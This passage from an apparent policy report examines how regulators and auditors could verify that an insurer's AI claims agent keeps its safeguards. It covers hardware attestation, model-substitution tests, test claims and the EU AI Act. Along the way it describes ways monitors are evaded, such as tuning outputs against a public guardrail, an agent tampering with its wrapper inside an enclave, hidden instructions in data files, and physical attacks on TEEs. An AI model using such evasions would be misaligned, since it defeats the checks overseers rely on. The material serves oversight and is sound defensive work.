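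The developer first puts the guardrail inside a wrapper program, through which all of the agent's inputs and outputs must pass. The TEE loads and measures the wrapper. Only then does the developer load the private agent, so the measurement does not cover it. Each exchange then works as follows:

1. The user sends a request, *x*.
2. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail and produces a response, *r*.
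3. The wrapper calculates *d* = *H*(*x*, *r*), a hash of the request and response together, and asks the TEE for a report.
4. The TEE signs a report containing *d* and the wrapper's measurement, *m*.
5. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the measurement of the published wrapper, and recalculates *d* from the request and the response.

The value *m* identifies which guardrail program ran, and *d* ties that run to one response. A developer who generated an answer without the guardrail could not attach a proof from another conversation, because *d* would not match.

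Jin and colleagues built the system on AWS Nitro Enclaves for agents made with the open-source program OpenClaw. They also ran one of these agents as a bot on the messaging app Telegram, where users could ask for a proof in the chat. To test the system, they acted as a dishonest developer. Verification detected all 10 alterations to a line of guardrail code, all 100 to a byte of the signed report, and all 100 to a response. As with the tests of the agent flight recorder, these results mainly confirm that the system's code works.

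Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25 to 38 percent slower. The average response to one set of questions took 2.8 seconds, up from 2.05. Producing each report added about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took the user about 5 milliseconds.

The server cost 19.2 cents an hour compared with about 1 cent, or 18.5 times as much, because the enclave keeps the guardrail and its dependencies in memory and so needs a larger machine. Over a 30-day month, that is roughly $138 compared with $7.50. The difference might matter to a hobbyist with a free bot, but an insurer could easily afford it.

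The guardrail's accuracy is a much bigger problem. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught only 54 percent of the unsafe content in the test, and 41 percent of what it flagged was safe. A user could receive a valid proof with an unsafe response that the guardrail had classified as safe. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the proof as a proof of safety, since it shows only that the guardrail ran.

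Publishing the guardrail also helps a dishonest developer, who can test outputs on a copy until something harmful gets through. Suppose the insurer attached to every refusal letter a proof that the public monitor had examined the refusal. The insurer could still try different wordings on its own copy of the monitor and instruct the agent to use one that the monitor never flags, and every letter would come with a valid proof.

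The agent might also bypass the guardrail from inside the enclave. The developer loads the agent after the measurement, so an agent that can run arbitrary commands could interfere with the wrapper. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only text, such as instructions, and no executable code.

The tested system also ran partly outside the enclave, calling both the agent's model and Llama Guard over the internet from companies that host them. The measurement shows which service the wrapper was written to call, and the wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service. But the proof does not show which model that service used to answer.

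### Phones that check before they send

Apple uses attestation to protect the requests that iPhones and other devices send to its servers for AI processing. The service, announced in June 2024, is meant to prevent anyone but the user, even Apple's staff, from accessing personal data. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes the measurements of all the code on these servers in an append-only public log. Before sending anything, a device checks that the server's attested measurements match a release in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

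If Apple put unlisted software on a server, devices would refuse to send it data. xAI's publication of Grok's instructions has no equivalent check.

Apple also removed the tools that administrators normally use to get into a running server. The servers have no remote shell (a way to run commands from another computer), no debugging mode and no general-purpose logging. Staff can collect only predefined statistics. All code needs Apple's signature, and nobody can load more code while the server is running, so the attestation covers all the code on the machine. These restrictions apply even during an outage, when other companies would let engineers log in.

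Apple hides users' identities from the system that assigns requests to servers, to stop an attacker from steering a particular person's data to a compromised machine. Hiding identities would also help against an organisation that tries to deceive inspectors. If the insurer can recognise the regulator's test claims, it can send them to a server running the approved software and send everyone else's to a different server. It cannot do this if it does not know who sent each claim, or if every claimant's device checks for itself which software the server is running.

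Independent researchers can inspect the software, and Apple pays them for important findings. However, Apple promises only to publish each version within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if an update comes out. A harmful version could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it. The log would preserve evidence of that version but would not prevent the harm.

*PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, identifies a more basic limit on what attestation can guarantee users, which is that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple also designs the chip, writes the software and runs the servers, so it is vouching for itself. A third-party observer monitors the checks on new servers, and Apple has commissioned an independent auditor to examine its controls over the system that prepares those servers for use. Both measures make secret cheating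 harder, but users still have to trust Apple's keys.

The insurer could convince sceptics more easily because it does not make its own chips. A dishonest insurer could forge a report only by exploiting a flaw in the chip or getting the manufacturer's help, whereas Apple could forge one using only its own keys.

Apple's 2024 description also applies only to servers with Apple's chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new version of Apple's assistant Siri runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini model and on Nvidia chips. Guarantees that depended on Apple's hardware therefore need new evidence for Nvidia's.

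### An attested test score

Attestation can also prove that a model passed a test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where an AI company and its auditor don't trust each other. The company does not want to hand over its model, and the auditor does not want to reveal the test questions because the company could train the model on them.

The solution has three steps. First, the company can have a TEE compress the model to a smaller size and certify which original it came from. Next, the company and the auditor each send encrypted material to a TEE, which runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. Finally, when someone uses the model, another TEE loads it, stops if the model's hash differs from the audited one, and otherwise signs each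 answer. The user can confirm that the answer came from the model that received the score.

This would detect an insurer that switched to a cheaper claims model after the audit, or installed the wrong version by mistake. But the audit score applies only to the model. If a developer deleted the approval step from the harness, the model's hash would not change, so the audit result would still be valid. The insurer might reasonably want both an attested audit, which shows how a model performed on a past test, and Proof-of-Guardrail, which shows that a particular check ran on a particular answer.

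The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, at about 1.8 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without a TEE. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on a similar processor without one and 12 cents on the graphics chip. Using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and the TEE then roughly doubled it. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on graphics chips with TEE support to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use.

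The compressed model also scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed one. If a company audits the compressed version and deploys the original, users therefore have to accept audit results that only approximate the behaviour of the model they are using.

### Evidence that the deployer's own software reports

Two papers from November 2026 apply the term "attestation" to AI agents without using a TEE. Both systems could help the insurer, but they depend on software that its administrators control.

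Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, consider agents that send requests to other organisations. The organisation that runs an agent records the approved model and tools, and a hash of the approved instructions, in the agent's credentials. With each request, the agent's server reports what it is running now, and the receiving organisation compares this report with the credentials. Nguyen and Husain found no other open-source tool that let an outside organisation check an agent's model, tools and instructions.

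In the simulation, the check stopped every attempt to swap the model. Without it, no swap was stopped, because the replacement model did the job and gave no sign of the change. The check also stopped every attempt to alter the agent's instructions, up from 27 percent when the model's own refusals were the only safeguard.

However, the simulation ran the check in the same process as the agent, using measurements that the server reported about itself. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that this cannot protect against someone who controls the server, and did not build a hardware version. The insurer's developer could change the instructions and have the server report the old hash. The perfect scores show that the comparison works when the server's reports are accurate, which is enough to catch a careless update.

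*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system that checks what agents do on shared research computers without changing the agents' code. A collector in the operating system records the files an agent opens, the programs it starts and the network addresses it contacts. Every second, the collector signs a summary and sends it to a central program, which compares the activity with a list of permitted actions. AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack tested, in three trials each, typically within about half a second.

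Li and colleagues designed AEGIS to counter an outsider who hijacks an agent, for example with instructions hidden in a data file. They assume that the operating system, the collector and the job scheduler are trustworthy, but the organisation that owns the computers runs all three. An administrator there could widen the list of permitted actions or replace the collector.

| System | What the evidence covers | What signs or reports it | Could the server's administrator fake it using software alone? |
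|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The public guardrail program, the request and the response | AWS's TEE | No, unless the wrapper has a flaw |
| Private Cloud Compute | All code on the server | Apple's chip | No, but Apple controls the keys |
| Attestable audits | The model, the test and the score | AWS's TEE | No, unless the attested program has a flaw |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | The model, tools and instructions | The agent's own server | Yes |
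| AEGIS | Files, programs and network connections | The organisation's collector | Yes |

The two approaches could work together. Newer TEEs can hold a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The hardware could therefore measure a collector like the one in AEGIS, and the collector could report what the agent did after start-up. An administrator who replaced the collector would change the measurement. Neither November paper tests this combination.

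### "The configuration is attested, so the deployment is safeguarded"

If an insurer passes attestation and tells its regulator that its claims agent is therefore safeguarded, it is relying on several further assumptions, any of which could be false.

The measurement has to include the safeguards. If the attested program reads its payment limit from a database outside the TEE, a developer can change the limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros without changing the measurement. The insurer could build the limit into the measured program, but then even an authorised override after a storm would change the hash and fail the check. It would be better for the program to include its current limit in the signed report. RFC 9334 allows a verifier to accept a range of values, so the audit firm could accept any limit up to 5,000 euros, or up to 15,000 with a valid signed override.

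The measurement also doesn't cover the claims agent's model, because the model runs on the provider's servers. The insurer's TEE can show which provider and model its program requests, but only the provider can supply evidence of which model produced the response.

Material that the program loads after start-up can change its behaviour without changing the measurement. For example, one sentence added to its instructions could tell the agent to refuse any claim with a missing receipt. The measured program could include a hash of its current instructions in each report, which would show whether they had changed since the regulator reviewed them. Claim documents are harder to deal with because every one is different, and a letter written to mislead the agent can succeed even when the agent's code and instructions are exactly as approved. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running program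 can also leave the start-up measurement unchanged, and a new nonce would not reveal the attack. Restarting the program regularly would remove some of these intrusions but would not fix the flaw.

Even a perfect report describes only one machine, so it cannot show that the insurer has no other server handling claims without a monitor, or that staff are not pasting claims into a chatbot. To ensure that payments go through the attested program, the insurer could arrange for only that program to receive the password to the payment system. A developer's script on another server would not have the password and could not pay anyone. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which a manufacturer's service releases the key to a confidential model only after a device passes attestation. Like the payment gate, restricting the password does not prevent wrongful refusals, which would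 still require a rule that a refusal letter without a valid proof has no effect.

The insurer must also be unable to tamper with the hardware, because research published in 2025 showed that people with physical possession of a machine can undermine its attestation. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope for the company's trusted execution environment (TEE) technology and that AMD plans no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also states that such attacks are out of scope.

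Attestation is therefore much weaker evidence if the server is in the insurer's own building. A claims handler or a developer working from home still could not forge a report, but an organisation that set out to deceive its regulator could give a specialist the machine and plenty of time to forge one. Renting a server from a large cloud company puts the hardware out of the insurer's reach, unless the cloud company takes part in the deception.

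The regulator would then need to know that the server is in the cloud company's data centre, which ordinary attestation does not show. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes combining the TEE's report with evidence from a separate security chip in the same machine, to prove that the program is running on hardware in a trusted data centre. Its prototype ran on Google Cloud with Intel processors. The method addresses the insurer's access to the machine but makes the regulator depend on the data centre's operator as well as the chip's manufacturer.

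The approved safeguards also have to work. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, observe that a credential showing what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the insurer's monitor catches 54 percent of wrongful refusals, as Llama Guard did with unsafe content, it will miss 46 of every 100, even if attestation proves that it examined them all. Someone has to measure how many it misses by testing it on claims for which the right answer is already known.

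## Checking behaviour when the configuration cannot be trusted

An insurer that forges its logs, or even its hardware's signed reports, still has to pay or refuse each claim, and outsiders can observe the result. An auditor can therefore test some safeguards without relying on anything the insurer reports about itself, much as researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road.

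### Test claims

Suppose a regulator asks an auditor to check whether a second person really approves the insurer's payments above 5,000 euros. The auditor takes out ordinary policies and submits claims of about 9,000 euros through the website customers use. A claimant never sees the approval step, and the insurer would pay a valid claim with or without it, so each test claim needs a flaw that the agent tends to miss but an attentive approver would catch, such as a repair invoice dated before the damage. If the insurer pays, the approval step was either skipped or failed to stop a flawed claim. The regulator has to authorise the exercise because submitting false claims would otherwise be fraud.

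Let *f* be the share of large claims that skip the approval and *n* the number of test claims. A single test claim goes through the approval with probability 1 − *f*, and all of them do with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one skips it is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of claims skip the approval, a set of 300 random test claims has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that skips it, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For the same chance, the auditor needs only 29 claims if 10 percent skip the approval, but 2,995 if 0.1 percent do. Test claims are therefore good for finding a safeguard that someone has switched off altogether, but poor for finding one fraudulent payment a year. If all 300 claims go through the approval, the auditor can conclude that the rate of skipping is probably below 1 percent, but not that it is zero.

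The formula assumes that test claims are as likely to skip the approval as real ones. If the insurer drops the approval only after storms and the auditor's test claims all arrive in a calm month, they will not reveal this, however many there are. The auditor should therefore spread the test claims across seasons, days of the week and types of damage.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every skipped approval. If the agent spots the flaw half the time and refuses the claim itself, the chance of detection with 300 claims falls to 78 percent, and the auditor needs about 600 claims to raise it to 95 percent again. The auditor can also wrongly conclude that an approval was skipped, because an approver who clicks without reading lets flawed claims through too. Policyholders and shareholders lose the same protection either way, but the auditor needs other evidence to tell a missing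 approval from a careless one.

Above all, the insurer must be unable to tell test claims from real ones. New policies with no claims history, or photographs taken in the same room, could reveal the tests. 300 test claims would have only a 26 percent chance of exposing a 1 percent skip rate if the insurer recognised 90 percent of them and handled those properly. The auditor could submit fewer claims over a longer period, or recruit real policyholders who agree to share their correspondence. The auditor could also pick real claims at random after the insurer has decided them, when it is too late to treat them differently. The formula also works for these claims, but the auditor needs trustworthy evidence of whether someone approved each payment.

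### Which model is answering

Test claims may not reveal that the insurer has swapped its approved model for a cheaper one, because both might decide most claims the same way. Researchers have developed tests for a similar problem, in which a seller secretly supplies a different AI model from the one the customer paid for.

This problem does occur, at least among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models sold by three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but about 37 percent through the resellers. An insurer that bought access from such a reseller could be running the wrong model without knowing it.

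*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers can usually only send text and read the reply. The paper evaluates tests that compare replies statistically and tests that use log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word. Its later version calls such software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". Text comparisons take many queries and miss subtle substitutions, while log probabilities vary even when an honest provider runs the same model twice.

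Tests published since then are cheaper and more sensitive. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick at random from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the test compares these frequencies. Suppose the genuine model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 trials, and the model under test picks it in 15 of 50. The genuine model would pick 7 so rarely in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 50 trials. The full test asks five such questions 50 times each and combines the results. For the four models that Miao and colleagues costed, it was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time and cost less than five cents per audit.

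*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tells models apart by their choice of tools. The test offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one it calls. It distinguished all 630 pairs of models in the main experiment. When a provider added hidden instructions to an unchanged model, the test raised a false alarm in 1 of 15 trials, compared with 10 of 15 for the method from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares the models' replies.

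A dishonest seller can make detection harder by substituting only some of the replies. Wang and colleagues' test missed both of the substitutions they tried once half the requests went to the genuine model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this problem. It measures how surprising each reply would be if the genuine model had written it, adjusts for settings that affect all the replies, and counts those that still stand out. When 10 percent of 200 replies were substituted, it had at least a 69 percent chance of detection in 13 of 16 test cases. In the two cases where the company compared it with older tests, *Model Equality Testing* and the test in Zhu and colleagues' *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2026) detected nothing. But in one case where the substitute was the genuine model's predecessor, *API-TAIL* never detected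 it when 10 percent of replies were substituted, and rarely did at 25 percent.

The strictest test requires the provider's cooperation. A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the verifier agree on the seed, and the verifier checks the output against a trusted copy of the model. More than 98 percent of tokens match if the provider is honest. Within 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly detects a model that the provider has compressed to 4-bit numbers to save money. A mathematical proof of the computation would give a stronger guarantee, but one such system, cited in *DiFR*, takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a fairly small model.

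| Test | What the tester compares | What the tester needs | Would it reveal rewritten instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Choices from short lists | A trusted service running the claimed model | Sometimes |
| Wang and colleagues | Choices between equivalent tools | A trusted service or copy of the model | Rarely, if the change is small |
| *API-TAIL* | How surprising each reply is | A copy of the model | It aims to tolerate ordinary default instructions |
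| Karvonen and colleagues | Each token with the expected one | A copy of the model, the seed and the full input | Probably, if the verifier uses the approved instructions |

### Why these tests reveal little about approvals

A test that ignores added instructions avoids false accusations against honest providers. This is a drawback for an auditor of the insurer, because rewriting the instructions is one of the easiest ways for staff to change the agent. Miao and colleagues' test is more sensitive to such changes, but they acknowledge that it cannot show whether a mismatch comes from a different model, an added tool or some other change. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model was swapped.

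None of these tests can show whether the approval rule or the log is working, because both run outside the model and staff can switch them off without changing its replies.

The auditor also needs access to the model, and can't easily ask the claims agent to pick a colour two hundred times through a claims form. The insurer would have to connect the auditor directly to its model, and a dishonest insurer could connect the auditor to the approved model while a cheaper one handled the claims. It could also switch models after the test, and Zhang and colleagues warn that passing once does not show that the model will stay consistent later. These tests are therefore more useful to an insurer checking its supplier than to a regulator checking the insurer.

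### Matching payments with approvals

Reconciliation means comparing the insurer's records with records that someone else keeps. Suppose the regulator gets the insurer's March statement directly from the bank, and it lists 400 payments above 5,000 euros. The insurer's March log has matching approvals for 396. Two of the missing approvals turn up in the February log, because the bank took a few days to make those payments. The insurer has to explain the other two.

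The auditor then adds up the smaller payments on each claim. Two payments of 4,000 euros on the same claim on the same day suggest a split payment. To look for forged approvals, the auditor can check the approvers' names against the staff holiday calendar and ask a sample of approvers whether they remember the claims. If an approver was on a flight at the time of the approval, someone else probably used their login.

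Reconciliation has two advantages over test claims. A computer can check every payment and so find a single missing approval among thousands, and there is no test claim for the insurer to recognise and prepare for. But a bank statement cannot be used to check refusals, or to find warnings that the monitor failed to give.

An independent loss adjuster could reassess a random sample of refused claims. Suppose that 3 percent of refusals were wrong when the insurer last tested its monitor, and the adjuster now disagrees with 12 out of 100. The monitor may be off or the agent may have become worse, and either would justify a closer look. Because the insurer could leave its worst refusals off the list from which the sample is drawn, the auditor should also find some refused policyholders independently, for example through complaints to an ombudsman, and check that they are on the list. These cases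 shouldn't be used to estimate the error rate, because complaints aren't a random sample.

### Inspection without notice

An insurer that knows the date of an inspection can restore the approved configuration the day before, much as the Indian laboratory switched on its audit trail. Unannounced visits make this harder. If the monitor is off on a random 20 percent of working days, an inspector has a 20 percent chance of finding it off in one visit. The chance of finding it off at least once rises to 67 percent with five visits on random days, and to 96 percent with 14.

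These figures assume that nobody can switch the monitor back on between the inspectors' arrival and their first check, but with software that may take only seconds. Before the visit, the inspectors should therefore ask the model's provider and the bank to preserve their records, because records of the previous month are better evidence than a setting that someone could have changed that morning. On arrival, they should copy the live settings and the edit history before interviewing anyone, and then watch staff process the next real claims.

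### Staff who report what they see

Employees can explain what test claims and bank statements cannot show, such as who ordered a change and why, but they take a serious risk by speaking up. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but a claims handler at an insurer could hardly count on such coverage.

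In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including financial services, consumer protection and data protection. The AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act itself. The directive covers workers and contractors in ordinary companies, including the insurer's staff as well as engineers at an AI provider. They can report to an authority without first telling their employer, and they need only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. But the directive covers only breaches of law, so if the insurer set the 5,000-euro limit only for its own benefit, an employee who reports that a colleague ignored it may have no protection.

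The United States has no general federal law of this kind. According to Sayidali and colleagues, federal protection for private-sector staff usually depends on the type of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only people who report legal violations. California's SB 53 is specific to AI, but it regulates companies that develop the most advanced models, not businesses that only use them. Sayidali and colleagues add that it protects safety disclosures only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of people it protects.

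The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would reach further. It would cover employees and contractors of almost any business, and it refers to the "development, deployment, or use" of AI. It would protect reports to a supervisor, a regulator or Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double the lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

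Even so, the bill might not protect a developer at an American insurer who reports that someone has silenced the monitor that detects wrongful refusals. The report would have to concern a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. State law governs most American insurance, and an unpaid claim for a damaged kitchen does not endanger public health. The bill also excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors, so it might not cover some office agents.

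Senators introduced the bill in May 2025 and proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Congress had passed neither by late August. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in September.

### Safeguards that staff have never heard of

However strong their legal protection, employees can't report the loss of a safeguard they never knew about. A claims handler who joins the insurer after someone switched off the monitor sees nothing unusual. Even experienced colleagues may not notice, because a monitor that runs in the background never interrupts them.

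The insurer could reduce this problem by telling staff which safeguards cover their work and what they should see when each one is running. For example, it could feed the monitor one obviously wrongful refusal every morning and show the resulting alert to the whole claims department. If no alert appeared, forty people would know something was wrong. This would work well against an accident or a lone developer, but managers who wanted to deceive their staff could still have the software flag the morning test and ignore everything else.

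In that case, the only people who know about the change may be those who made it. The developer who silenced the monitor on a manager's orders would be the best witness, but might have to confess to misconduct to report it. If the report met the Senate bill's conditions, the bill would protect the developer from retaliation for reporting, but it offers no immunity for the change itself. To get such testimony, a regulator could promise lighter treatment to the first person who comes forward, as the SEC did for firms that reported their own missing messages.

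## What outside inspectors may already check

A regulator that suspects the insurer has switched off its monitor needs a legal right to check. Inspectors in gambling, road transport and finance have long had the right to inspect software and records that operators keep on their own premises. AI law grants fewer such rights so far, and most of its relevant duties do not yet apply.

### Slot machines in Nevada

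A casino gains if its slot machines pay out less than they should, so Nevada checks the machines' software itself. The state's Gaming Control Board approves a specific version of each program after laboratory tests. Its agents can then enter a casino without notice, calculate a hash of the software in a machine and compare it with the hash of the approved version. If the hashes differ, state law lets the agents seize the machine immediately, and the Nevada Gaming Commission can fine the casino or revoke its licence.

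An inspector could hash the insurer's harness and monitor in the same way, but would have nothing to compare the result with, because no public body approves versions of a claims agent.

The comparison also depends on honest inspectors. Ron Harris worked for the Board in the early 1990s, looking for flaws in the software of casino games. He altered some slot machines so that a particular sequence of coins triggered a jackpot. He also learned to predict the numbers in a computerised keno game, and in January 1995 an accomplice used his predictions to win $100,000 in Atlantic City. Staff at that casino became suspicious, investigators traced the scheme to Harris, and he was sentenced to seven years in prison.

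Harris knew the source code and also had physical access to the machines. An inspectorate can give those two kinds of access to different people, just as the insurer should separate the power to propose a new payment limit from the power to install it.

### Tachographs

Haulage companies can earn more if their drivers stay on the road longer than the law allows. EU law requires most heavy lorries and coaches to carry a tachograph, a sealed device that records driving time, breaks, speed and distance. One way to cheat is to put a magnet on the movement sensor, so that the tachograph records a moving lorry as parked.

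Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 divides tachograph checks among several parties. An approved workshop inspects each tachograph at least every two years, testing its calibration and looking for broken seals and for devices that falsify the record. National authorities audit the workshops, and every year they make unannounced technical checks on at least a tenth of them. Police and transport inspectors read the records at the roadside and at company premises. A separate directive requires each country to check at least 3 percent of the days that drivers work.

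Newer tachographs can also respond to an inspector's radio signal while the lorry drives past. They send warning signs, such as a power interruption, a sensor fault or driving without a valid driver card, rather than the full driving record. Inspectors use these signs to decide which lorries to stop. The regulation forbids automatic fines based on these data, and inspectors must delete them within three hours unless they suggest tampering or misuse. An inspector who stops a lorry and has good reason to suspect fraud can send it to a workshop for further tests.

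The server running the insurer's agent could send the supervisor a similar signal each day, containing a hash of the configuration, the number of overrides and the minutes the monitor was down, but no information about policyholders. An odd figure would justify a visit but would not prove a violation. The signal would be little use, though, if the insurer's developers could edit the program that sends it. Tachographs are harder to falsify because haulage companies do not make, seal or calibrate them.

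### Version numbers in vehicles

Carmakers now change a car's software after selling it. UN Regulation No. 156, which has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, requires manufacturers to track the software that affects a car's official approval. The manufacturer gives that software an identification number, which an inspector can read through the car's diagnostic port and compare with the number on the approval. If an update changes something the approval covers, the manufacturer has to get the approval extended and assign a new number.

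The approval authority also assesses how the manufacturer manages updates, and it issues a certificate that lasts for up to three years. It can withdraw approval from a manufacturer that breaks the rules. National vehicle inspections determine how often anyone reads the number in a car on the road.

This check is weaker than Nevada's because the inspector relies on a number the car reports instead of calculating a hash. The regulation requires manufacturers to protect the number from unauthorised changes, but an owner who managed to alter the software without changing the number could pass the inspection. The check would not have exposed Volkswagen either, because the test-recognition software was already in the cars when the company applied for certification and the numbers would have matched.

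### Brokers' records

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires US securities brokers to keep records of their orders, accounts and business messages for years. Until 2023, a broker that kept them electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite. It can now choose a tamper-evident system instead, which records every change and deletion in enough detail for an examiner to recreate the original.

Examiners from the SEC and from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, request records during examinations. FINRA schedules its examinations according to how risky it considers each firm. In 2016 it fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for keeping records in a form that staff could have altered, and did not have to show that anyone had done so. The later fines for unrecorded messaging concerned records that never reached the storage system.

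The rule also covers brokers that refuse to hand over their records. Before the 2023 change, a broker with electronic records needed an outside company that had independent access to them and had promised the SEC in writing to produce them if the broker did not. Now a senior executive of the broker can make that promise instead. This saves money and gives one named person a reason to keep the records accessible, but it helps little if the leadership is hiding something. A supervisor worried about the insurer's whole organisation would want the older arrangement for its log.

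### Machinery that records interventions

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closest to a legal duty to record circumvention. A machine will have to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software and of changes to its configuration. The log of interventions and of new versions of safety software must cover the five years after each upload, and authorities can demand it to check whether the machine complies.

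This should expose a worker who reprograms an interlock, but not one who leaves the interlock's loose part in the switch.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removes machinery from the AI Act's direct rules for high-risk systems. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including requirements for keeping logs, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

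### Is the claims agent high-risk?

The AI Act's duties on logs and human oversight cover only systems that it classifies as high-risk, so the insurer first has to settle whether its system is one. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses. For insurance, the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance. Deciding whether to pay a home insurance claim, such as one for a flooded kitchen, falls outside that entry.

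The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. The law firm William Fry reads the draft as excluding systems that insurers use only for claims management. On that reading, the insurer's agent is not high-risk, even though wrongly refusing a claim could ruin a policyholder.

The agent would fall under Annex III if the insurer sold health policies and let it use past claims to set next year's premiums, or if it decided who qualifies for health benefits on behalf of a public authority. An AI tool that read the approval log to evaluate claims handlers could fall into a different Annex III category, which covers the management of workers.

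*High-risk AI systems*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists exceptions for systems in these categories that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare an assessment. The provider decides whether an exception applies, but it must document its reasoning before it sells the system, and authorities can ask to see the document. A provider whose agent does nothing listed in Annex III does not have to write this document.

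### Duties that start in December 2027

Even if the insurer uses its agent to price health policies, the high-risk duties do not bind it in December 2026, because the Omnibus postponed them for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

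The European Parliament and Council also kept an exemption for older systems. The duties will cover a system that was in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. An insurer that launches a pricing agent in November 2027 could run it for years without these duties if it makes no significant design changes.

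The first of the postponed duties concerns human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can monitor it, reject its output and stop it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Only remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, generally requires two people to confirm a result, so the insurer's rule about a second approver would remain its own choice. Article 14 mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the experiments with approval prompts illustrate, but it does not require oversight that holds up against the deployer's own administrators.

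High-risk systems will also have to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the records must help identify risks and substantial modifications. The article does not require a tamper-evident log or a copy outside the organisation, so a log that an administrator can edit might satisfy it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough for compliance, because many failures come from how people delegate work and exercise oversight.

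Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, and so must deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other laws may require longer, and insurers must keep these logs with the documents they retain under financial law. If six months is the only minimum that applies, and a deployer's developer switches off a monitor in January, the deployer could lawfully have deleted January's log by the time a customer complains in September.

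Article 26, the most relevant to circumvention, requires the deployer to use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the instructions call for a monitor, the insurer's board cannot authorise removing it. The deployer must also suspend the system and inform the authorities if it has reason to think that using it as instructed creates certain serious risks. For a large company, the fine for a breach can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

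An insurer that built its own agent would write its own instructions. It would have to meet the Act's requirements for providers, but for insurance pricing it would do the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body.

### When a change makes the deployer a provider

According to the European Commission's text of Article 25, a deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. An insurer that used a general office assistant to price health policies would meet the third condition. The original provider must normally supply documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give technical access for testing. It doesn't have to do so if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

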